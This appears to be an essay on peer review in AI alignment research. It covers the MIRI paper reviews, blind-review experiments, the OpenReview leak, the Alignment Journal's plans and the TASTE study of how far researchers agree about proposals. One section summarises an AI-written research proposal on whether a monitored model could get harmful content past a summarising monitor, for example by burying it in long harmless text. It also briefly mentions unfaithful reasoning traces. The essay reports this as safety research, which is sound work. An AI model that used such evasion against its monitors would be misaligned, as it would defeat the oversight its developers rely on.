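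He also accepted that the algorithms were impractical, but said that MIRI wasn't looking for practical ones. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe calculations that no computer could ever finish, so he considered a doubly exponential algorithm, which does finish, to be progress.

One reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* didn't use a standard algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that algorithm fails. A coin flip decides all the results in a batch, another flip decides a larger batch, and so on, but the learner sees a batch's results only once it is over. After a large batch of heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has an excellent record. The algorithm then trusts that forecaster about the next batch, which depends on a new flip. If the review had been private, this objection would probably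 have gone unanswered.

Soares thought the larger disagreement came from two assumptions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily influence what kind of advanced AI people build first. The external reviewers hadn't been asked about either assumption, and a proof can't settle them. Soares added that MIRI's choice of problems depended on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to explain.

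### Had the reviewers judged the right thing?

Soares continued the argument in public that autumn, telling donors that MIRI had chosen its papers for a different purpose and that they probably weren't well suited to external review. The papers illustrated two approaches that proved hard to reconcile, and the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step was noticing that the approaches conflicted. If he had been trying to show technical skill, he might have sent the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch. Even so, he had few papers to choose from, because MIRI had released only ten directly related to its agendas in the previous 15 months.

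He attributed much of the problem to an honest miscommunication. He had meant to tell Beckstead that these papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He believed that Open Philanthropy thought he was dismissing only the external reviews, and so had still given weight to the internal ones.

One critic found this hard to accept. The critic argued that because people had long doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, MIRI should have sent the papers academics would respect most. The critic also struggled to imagine a fairer evaluation, since Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and experts had read the papers. The critic thought the simpler explanation was that MIRI wasn't doing very much good research. Soares replied that he had explained the agenda badly. Dewey had written up his understanding midway through the process, which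 revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares thought he should have checked for them much earlier.

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained why he was giving his annual donation to MIRI for the first time, though he did not fully endorse its approach. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because he would be delighted if a bright student told to work on AI safety alone for a few years produced something like MIRI's output. He suspected that the reviewers had mostly assessed how hard the theorems were to prove, while he cared more about whether MIRI was building a useful theory.

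One of the reviewers answered that he and several others cared a great deal about theory. He pointed to the external review of *Inductive Coherence*, in which the reviewer had questioned whether MIRI had defined the right property. He also thought that one can't judge a definition separately from what people prove with it. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the reviews were at least significantly about theory. He and Open Philanthropy still disagreed about how to treat work whose value its authors can't explain clearly. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy was more sceptical.

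The published reviews support the reviewer. The independent academics discussed whether the definitions and assumptions made sense and how hard the proofs were. They judged the papers' relevance to a theory of reasoning but left relevance to AI safety to the advisers. The most damaging conclusion for MIRI, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI, therefore came from people inside the field rather than from the independent academics.

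### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Dewey set out at length his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the kind of research in the reviewed papers. He understood MIRI to be arguing that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is powerful enough, and that even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. In this argument, developers without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they need that account first.

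Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes could be catastrophic. But he thought MIRI's kind of theory had only about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a real AI system.

He also expected a very promising agenda to have won more supporters among AI researchers, a concern he based partly on the 2016 reviews. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, so he doubted that they had simply misunderstood it or disliked MIRI. Given both concerns, he estimated around a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly if researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

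Dewey then halved this to about 10%, because he thought it was more promising to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI would have to reach any very harmful decision through a series of steps that people endorsed. He admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose and that researchers had done very little work on it.

He also gave an example that weakens his argument from the lack of supporters. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social factors and poor communication. He didn't think these explained the lack of support for the reviewed research, partly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory work were impressed, and he knew of no similar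 group of AI researchers.

Dewey considered a 10% chance high enough to continue some of this research, since few others would pay for it. He also gave weight to the judgement of MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful, and thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

Soares replied that some early design choices look small but are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose a simple way to mark where a piece of text ends, and it has caused security flaws ever since. He thought mistakes about how an AI should reason could be similar.

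### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the first grant. Open Philanthropy had planned to wait longer before increasing its support, but changed its mind mainly because of one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction.

Open Philanthropy didn't name this researcher, but said that they were interested in AI safety, that the machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding, and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers agreed. Nobody with comparable qualifications had been as excited about MIRI's technical work before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted this explanation and said that Open Philanthropy now had a higher opinion of MIRI's technical output.

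A funder that keeps asking experts will probably find an enthusiast eventually, even for a weak agenda. If each expert has a 10% chance of liking the work for reasons unrelated to its merit, the chance that at least one of 12 will like it is about 72%. In this case, though, one person's view may reasonably have outweighed a dozen others, because the new reviewer had assessed a result that the external reviewers in 2016 never saw and that MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

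On balance, the views of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-qualified supporter is better evidence for that than for the work probably being useful. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made other grants in the field by then. Open Philanthropy later granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the recommendation of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

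The critic who argued with Soares had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The critic lost, and Shulman asked for the money to go to MIRI.

### Signed reviews of Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival was reviewed differently. Its reviewers were invited partly because they disagreed, and signed their reviews. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared the report's worst case to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power.

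Because the reviews were signed, readers could question the choice of reviewers. One reader thought the reviewers were individually great but was surprised that none were mainstream machine learning researchers. Nobody could check the MIRI panel this way, because Open Philanthropy had given only the outside reviewers' job titles and said that they had relevant expertise. But the computer scientist who thought MIRI's researchers lacked "computer science sensibilities" might have been more polite in a signed review. Studies of peer review have tested whether hiding names changes what reviewers write.

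Choosing people who disagree helps find objections, but it makes the balance of opinion among them hard to interpret. If half of such a panel rejects a report, that may only reflect whom the organisers invited. Open Philanthropy chose MIRI's external reviewers for their technical expertise, so their shared lack of enthusiasm is somewhat better evidence of what other computer scientists would have thought.

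## Peer review with hidden authors, hidden reviewers or paid reports

The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 were anonymous, but they knew whose work they were reading, which could have affected their verdicts. Single-blind review hides only the reviewer's name, so a junior researcher can criticise a paper without worrying that its author will later turn down their grant application in reprisal. Double-blind review also hides the author's name, which is meant to stop reviewers from giving a paper more credit because someone well known wrote it.

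### An experiment with hidden names

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. When its 2017 programme chairs had to consider hiding authors' names, they first ran an experiment, which Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*.

The reviewers were randomly split into two groups of 121, and only one group could see who had written each paper. Reviewers first bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review. Each paper then went to two reviewers from each group. Of the 500 papers that remained under consideration, 453 received all four reviews and the rest received three.

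Because every paper got the same treatment, no author could complain of being put in the less favourable half of the experiment. But Tomkins and colleagues had to end the experiment before the reviewers discussed the papers, and from then on everyone could see the authors' names. They therefore measured the effect of names on bids and scores, but not on acceptances.

Reviewers who saw authors' names bid to review fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't) and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

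The effect on scores was larger. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who couldn't see names. They then compared papers of equal estimated quality to test whether reviewers who could see names were more likely to give a positive score when an author was famous or worked somewhere prestigious. "Famous" meant having at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications. The companies counted as prestigious were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

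They reported the results as changes in the odds, meaning the chance of a positive score divided by the chance of any other. A paper with a 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.10 makes them 2.1 to 3, which is a chance of 41%. The last column does this calculation for each kind of author:

| Paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% range | A 25% chance becomes |
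|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 41% |
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.5 | 35% |
| At a top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 34% |
| A woman | 219 | 0.78 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 21% |

The range for women includes 1, so this experiment alone doesn't show a bias against them, although Tomkins and colleagues found a significant one when they pooled its results with those of earlier studies. Average scores were about the same whether or not reviewers saw names, but seeing names changed which papers they scored more generously.

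These figures may be too high for two reasons. Reviewers mostly got papers they had bid for, so someone who saw the names may have picked a paper because they already liked the author's work. The estimate of quality was also rough, since two reviewers who couldn't see names often disagreed about the same paper. If famous researchers do write better papers, a rough estimate will miss some of that difference, and the missed part will look like favouritism. But the figures could also be too low, because the papers themselves had no names on them. Reviewers who could see names elsewhere in the system, but forgot or didn't care to look, were in effect reviewing blind.

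Tomkins and colleagues also summarise an experiment that did not need to estimate quality, because every reviewer read the same paper. Okike and colleagues invented a study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and arranged for a journal to send it out for review. Of the 119 people who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more likely to give a favourable verdict, with odds about three times as high.

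Hiding names doesn't help every outsider, though. In the late 1980s the economist Rebecca Blank ran an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at middle-ranking institutions and authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names. Many alignment researchers work outside academia, so they may not gain from anonymity.

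Deference also isn't obviously a mistake. Tomkins and colleagues accept that a reviewer who knows the author may judge the paper better, and by Carlsmith's reasoning this should be especially true where the work is hard to check. The argument for hiding the name is that readers can weigh an author's record themselves. If the reviewer has already weighed it, a reader who trusts both the review and the author's reputation will count the same evidence twice.

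### Recognising a hidden author

Removing the name from a paper may not hide who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hill and Provost, whose program identified an anonymous paper's author 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. So double-blind review is least reliable for the people reviewers are most likely to defer to. Human reviewers seem to be worse than the program at identifying authors, since other studies found that their guesses were often wrong.

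A reviewer may be able to find out who wrote a paper if it is already online under the author's name. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that uses double-blind review, told authors in 2016 that they could post their papers publicly before submitting them. It asked reviewers not to search for the papers, but let them continue reviewing if they already knew the work. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

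Alignment is a much smaller field than economics, and its researchers often discuss ideas on public forums long before they write a paper. An anonymous submission about direct translators and human simulators would make most specialists think of ARC. They might be wrong, since anyone can work on eliciting latent knowledge, but even a wrong guess can distort a review. A reviewer could give a student's paper the credit they would give Christiano, or judge it harshly because they are tired of ARC's approach.

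Anonymity can also hide a conflict of interest. A reviewer who doesn't know that a paper is by their former supervisor has no reason to withdraw. This was another of the American Economic Association's reasons for ending double-blind review. At WSDM, 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw names had a conflict on record, compared with 47 of the 121 who didn't see them, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. An editor who knows both names can check for conflicts instead, but in a small field the editor may have conflicts too.

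### The OpenReview leak

Reviewers' anonymity depends on the people and software that keep their names secret. Many AI conferences run their reviewing through a website called OpenReview. In November 2025, a fault in the site let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers). The conferences affected included the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which was then reviewing papers for its 2026 meeting.

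ICLR (2025) reported that its organisers learned of the fault on 27 November and that OpenReview fixed it quickly. By then someone had used it to collect the names. In a later retrospective, ICLR confirmed the leak and called the incident an unprecedented disruption.

The leak came while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers. An author who knew a reviewer's name could have privately asked them for a better score or threatened them. On the evening of 28 November, OpenReview restored the reviews to an earlier version and new area chairs took over the papers, but these steps couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again. Three days later, the organisers wrote to reviewers about the support available to them.

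The fault also exposed people at many other conferences. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* called using or sharing the leaked names a serious violation of the conference's rules and warned people against harassment and retaliation. But a rule against retaliation is hard to enforce when it can be as subtle as a lukewarm reference two years later. Alignment researchers have more reason to worry about this than most, because the person whose agenda they criticised may be one of only a few potential employers.

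### Two proposals by an AI model

In December 2025, Baig, Joren and Benton entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship run by the company that makes the Claude models. The people choosing between proposals didn't know that any were by a model. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton report the trial in an appendix to *TASTE*, their paper on whether AI models can judge safety research.

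Baig and colleagues had the model write 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. One researcher read all 40 and picked three, and the other two researchers chose the best two of those three. They then rearranged the text to look like a typical proposal for the programme and made small changes to the style.

The proposal that ranked last concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer. Researchers had already found that the written reasoning becomes more faithful if the model breaks a question into smaller ones. The proposal was to try many other changes of format, such as asking the model to check its work or cite its sources, and to test whether the useful ones could be combined.

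The other proposal was about systems in which one model summarises another's reasoning so that people can monitor it. The researchers would test whether the monitored model could get something harmful past the summariser, for example by burying it in a long stretch of harmless text. The proposal ranked 37th out of 74. If people wrote all the proposals except these two, it ranked above 36 of theirs and below the other 36.

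Nobody noticed that a model had written either proposal. This would be stronger evidence if the selectors had been looking for AI-written proposals, but in a real selection round they usually aren't. The trial doesn't show that the model's typical proposal was average by human standards, because Baig and colleagues submitted the best two of 40, and the model didn't choose them. The researchers call the trial anecdotal. With only two proposals, and with experts who often disagree about which is better, a second panel might have ranked them quite differently.

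Baig and colleagues caution that researchers had at most 30 minutes to review a proposal. They think the result partly reflects the limits of such quick reviews and partly shows that models can produce good proposals. The trial can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could give the same proposals to reviewers who have a few days to read the earlier work and look for the step most likely to fail. If the summariser proposal stayed in the middle, that would favour the second explanation.

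A selector who is reading quickly but knows that an experienced researcher wrote a proposal can assume that the researcher has probably thought about the obvious difficulties. Under blind review, the selector has to find this out from the text, and a model can write text that looks as though somebody has thought about them. Blind reviewers therefore need more time to catch weak proposals as well as reviewers who can see names. Baig and colleagues don't say whether the selectors could see who had written the human proposals, so their trial doesn't show how much difference names made.

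### A journal that names its authors

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, requires authors to post a paper under their own names in a public archive before submitting it. This gives up the protection against deference that hiding authors would provide, though that protection might have been weak in such a small field. Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors, and the discussion stays confidential.

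Under its published plans, the Alignment Journal would name reviewers by default when it accepts a paper and keep their names secret when it rejects one. The founders hope that public credit will encourage careful reviews, but they admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected anonymously.

These rules could affect what reviewers recommend. A reviewer who criticises a powerful researcher's paper stays anonymous if the paper is rejected, but the researcher learns the reviewer's name if it is accepted. With only two or three reviewers, the researcher can probably work out who wrote which report. An author whose paper has been accepted has less reason to be angry, so this may rarely matter, but a nervous reviewer would be safer recommending rejection. The founders also point out that nobody can stop authors from asking a language model to guess a reviewer's identity from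 their writing style.

The journal also plans to list papers under review on its website, where any researcher can volunteer to review one. An editor decides whether to accept the offer. This could bring in people the editor has never met who care about the subject, but also an author's friends and rivals, or impostors. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 reviewer profiles that involved fake identities.

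### What a review is worth

Reviewers usually work for nothing, and the founders think this is one reason why reviews are slow and superficial. They plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Their suggested starting formula is:

payment = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing a public summary

Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. The page count excludes appendices, and "early" means before a four-week deadline.

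For a 20-page paper, the basic payment is $100 plus $400, or $500. An excellent review doubles this to $1,000. Finishing in two weeks adds $200 and writing the summary adds $300, for a total of $1,500. A reviewer who writes an ordinary report in three weeks, without the summary, gets $600.

For a paper of this length, the formula rewards quality more than speed, since excellent work adds $500 and finishing early adds less than $400. But for a five-page paper, the basic payment is only $200, so a reviewer would earn more by finishing three weeks early than by doing an excellent job.

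The founders suggest that editors, authors or the other reviewers could decide which reviews are excellent. Authors may prefer reviewers who like their papers, and editors may favour people they know, a risk the Alignment Journal recognises. The journal also worries that outsiders will see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people, including most government employees and some foreign students, can't accept payment. The journal would let them choose a charity to receive the money, but this is a weaker incentive.

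The founders think an average review cost of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

A trial at a medical journal offers some evidence on paying reviewers, though the journal didn't choose at random which ones to offer money. Half of the reviewers offered cash completed their reviews, compared with 42% of the others. Those offered cash typically finished in 11 days rather than 12, but editors gave both groups' reviews the same median score for quality. The Alignment Journal intends to pay more for excellent reviews, which might work better than paying everyone who finishes, but the trial doesn't show whether it would.

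### The trial run at ODYSSEY

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on alignment theory. Its organisers published nine papers from the first conference, held in 2024, but were unhappy with how they had handled the reviewing. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) explains that they had randomly assigned two papers to each person who submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two at most.

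They changed the rules for the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote the summary. They promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike. The cost came to roughly $850 per paper, for about two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each and one summary.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers may have needed to pay for the whole discussion rather than only the first report, or reviewers may have worked quickly at first because the conference was approaching. The pilot had no unpaid comparison group, and when the founders described it, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of it. ODYSSEY therefore shows that such a scheme can produce reviews, but not that the payments improved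 them.

### A summary written by a reviewer

The public summary, called a reviewer abstract, appears beside the authors' own abstract. The founders dislike the usual practice, in which experts spend hours reviewing a paper and the public learns only that it was accepted. At ODYSSEY they asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words to help readers decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers were supposed to describe specific weaknesses, not just call something weak.

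One abstract from ODYSSEY concerns a paper that extends an ARC conjecture to neural networks. ARC conjectured, roughly, that when a system has a very unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it. An anonymous reviewer describes the paper's main result as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but useful, and explains how the new conjecture differs from ARC's.

Another abstract, signed by Daniel Herrmann, discusses a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent would trust its own way of making decisions enough not to change it. Herrmann warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs disappointing. He thinks the main contribution is a clearer definition of a fair decision problem. He also points out that Demski designed the framework to prove results about one theory, which makes it less useful for comparing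 that theory with its rivals.

A reader on neither side could learn a lot from Herrmann's summary, much more than from the news that a journal had accepted the paper. The summary separates whether the proofs are hard from whether the definitions are useful, a distinction that caused a lot of trouble in the argument over MIRI's papers.

Authors don't have to agree with these abstracts, but they can ask for changes and withdraw the paper if they don't get them. An editor who doesn't want to lose an accepted paper may encourage the reviewer to soften a criticism. The ODYSSEY organisers were surprised by how few arguments there were over the abstracts. That could mean the abstracts were fair or that the reviewers were careful not to offend anyone.

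Rejected papers get no abstract. Papers under review appear on the website, so people can infer that the journal rejected a paper or that its authors withdrew it, but they won't learn why.

### Editors with agendas of their own

The Alignment Journal launched with eight senior editors, who control all its scholarly decisions, including acceptances and appeals. Its announcement of the board describes several of them as leaders of their own research programmes. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, an effort to find mathematical guarantees that an AI will be safe. Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, works on a mathematical theory of how and what neural networks learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose research includes AI systems that learn what people want by working with them.

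Such a journal would be difficult to run without people like these. Suppose someone submits a proof that Kosoy's framework can't provide one of its promised guarantees. The editor has to find reviewers who know the framework well enough to check the proof, and many of them will have helped build it. Kosoy could leave the decision to another senior editor, but that editor would probably still want her opinion. When the founders published their plans, they hadn't settled on a conflict-of-interest policy.

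The journal has a separate route for complaints. One of its seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers, can agree to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the senior and managing editors, so that somebody without a conflict of interest hears them. This would help an author who thinks an editor treated them unfairly, but the advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who have their own research agendas. A complaint about how the journal treated a criticism of debate, for example, shouldn't go to Irving.

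One of the journal's standards for acceptance is that a paper should be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. This may protect papers by unpopular schools of thought, because the editors don't have to believe that the whole field should care about them. The journal also welcomes refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so it could give work that finds flaws in proposals the same status as work that develops them.

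But many alignment proposals won't reach a reviewer. The journal's editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They will decline, without review, agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution and training methods that lack a principled basis and are supported mainly by their performance. The journal might therefore not review a laboratory's method that measurably reduces bad behaviour, or its detailed plan for using that method on future systems.

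The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. As of 7 October, there was no known announcement that it had opened submissions or published its first paper. Until papers appear, the best evidence of how its procedures work comes from ODYSSEY, where the same people were reviewing for a conference and had its deadlines to help them.

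## How far experts and AI models agree about a proposal's merit

Hiding an author's name helps only if reviewers can then tell how good the work is. If two experts reach opposite verdicts on the same anonymous proposal, the outcome depends on which of them the organiser happened to ask. Researchers study this by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often two judges independently reach the same verdict on the same item. For alignment proposals, the best evidence comes from TASTE, a test of research judgement that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026.

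### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the proposals. The model read 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program and worked out questions that might have led to them. One question asks how to prepare for an AI that attacks the weak points of the system monitoring it. The team added more questions and narrowed the list to 45. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection left three per question, or 135 in all. Because one model wrote everything, no author's reputation could influence the scores.

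The judges were ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored each proposal from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant something a trainee researcher might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time alignment researcher. Judges also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four judges first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and finally revised their scores.

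Baig and colleagues then took each judge's preference between two proposals and checked whether the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the same conversation, preferred the same one:

| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The judges' first opinions predicted each other barely better than chance, which would give 50%. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that people felt strongly about after talking, and the rise from 59% could easily be luck, because the two figures come from just 70 and 58 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of those 58 and agreed with the others 62% of the time.

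The judges could have agreed 53% of the time and still each done noticeably better than guessing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *q² + (1 − q)²*. If *q* is 0.62, they agree 53% of the time, and if *q* is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time. But this calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that the judges don't share the same mistakes, and the experiment tested neither assumption.

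The judges also had a hard job. The same model had written all the proposals and the weakest drafts had already been removed, so 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Funders normally receive some obviously bad applications, which makes agreement easier. The judges also had only 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the study doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

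Baig and colleagues left out some results that suggest weaker agreement. They collected scores on 24 more questions from four of the judges, but judged this data to be of lower quality because agreement was much lower. They may well be right, but dropping data for this reason makes the remaining judges look more consistent. They also had researchers compare the model's proposals with reworded human ones. The researchers preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time. Their preferences may therefore have been mostly noise, so they give little support to the blind trial in which an AI-written proposal ranked near the middle.

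### How filtering produces 77%

To build a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals in which one was clearly better. They kept a pair only if a judge was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They allowed pairs written for different questions, which gave them many more to choose from, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the judge's preference on 77% of these pairs.

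An invented example shows why the figure went up. Suppose experts agree 80% of the time when one proposal in a pair is clearly better and 50% of the time otherwise. If one pair in ten is clear, they will agree on 53% of all pairs. Removing unclear pairs until nine in ten are clear raises agreement to 77%, even though the experts are no better at judging.

The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how consistently a panel would choose between ordinary proposals. The 45 questions produced 135 pairs of proposals written for the same question, and the benchmark includes 18 of them. A panel deciding which projects to fund would also have to compare proposals like those in the other 117 pairs.

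The exact figure also depends on fairly arbitrary choices. When Baig and colleagues removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, it was about 70%. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had read both proposals, so the comparison used a different person's score for each. In their summary of the study, Baig and colleagues give a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 of 92 pairs where one researcher had scored both proposals.

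### Two committees for the same papers

Agreement is low outside alignment too. The NeurIPS conference has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021, when authors' names were hidden and the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers.

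So the committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, exactly the figure for TASTE's filtered pairs. But this is less impressive than it looks, because most submissions get rejected and two committees will agree on many rejections by luck. If each accepts a share *p* of papers at random, they disagree on *2p(1 − p)* of them. With the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 35%, so random committees would have agreed 65% of the time. A fairer comparison asks how much of the disagreement expected by chance the judges avoided:

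| Judgements | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Chance disagreement avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, everyone's first opinion | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| TASTE, filtered pairs | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 77% | 65% | 35% |

On this measure, a NeurIPS committee does about as well as a confident TASTE judge who has discussed the proposals. The committee has some advantages, since it normally includes at least three reviewers and an area chair, and they read finished papers with results rather than one-page plans.

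Reviewers agree least about which submissions are best. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions in 2021, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only three in common. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. This is a problem for contests such as the AI Alignment Awards, where about 6% of entries won a final prize. A second panel could probably have agreed with the first about most of the losers while choosing many different winners.

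Knowing the work better doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. The 2021 organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They treated each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. They warn against trying to remove the personal part altogether. Some decisions will be wrong in any case, and a mistake that every reviewer makes can shut out a whole type of paper for years. An unpopular alignment agenda may have a better chance with judges who disagree with each other than with judges who all dislike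 it.

### Why the judges disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the TASTE discussions, and an AI model, Fable 5, summarised and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One judge misread the proposal | 17% |
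| One judge didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both judges found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The shares are rough, since Fable 5 also devised the categories. But they suggest that a better procedure could prevent up to about 37% of the disagreements, namely those due to misreading, confusing text, unfamiliar research and uncertainty about the question. An organiser could let reviewers ask the author questions, give them a list of related work, and check that they can describe the proposal correctly before they score it. Dewey's attempt to write up MIRI's agenda in 2016 served as a check of this kind and exposed many misunderstandings.

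An organiser could eliminate disagreements about how much weight each criterion deserves by telling all the judges to count, for example, importance twice as much as novelty. The judges would then agree more often, but only because they were all applying the organiser's priorities. Disagreements about how well a technique will generalise are harder to remove, because settling them may require funding and running the proposed experiment.

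In one discussion, a judge liked a proposal to test whether attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules leave detectable traces inside it, because she thought it was a simple first step that others could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Each understood the other's reason, but neither changed their ranking.

Discussion may still raise agreement in a way that averaging can't. When Baig and colleagues averaged the strongly confident judges' first scores with their partners', agreement with the other pair was 57%, slightly lower than the 59% for the confident judges alone. After discussion, it was 68%. This makes sense if many differences come from mistakes. If one judge misreads a proposal and gives it a 2 while the other understands it and gives it a 4, averaging produces a 3, but talking may reveal the mistake. The evidence is thin,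 though, because the average was tested on only 44 comparisons. Some of the improvement may also have come from judges who became less confident during the discussion and dropped out of the strongly confident group.

### Rating an objection instead of a project

Judges may agree more when asked a narrower question. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Raters scored the quality of each critique from 0 to 1, without having to decide whether the text's conclusion was true. They separately rated features such as how central the critique's target was, how strongly the critique attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct.

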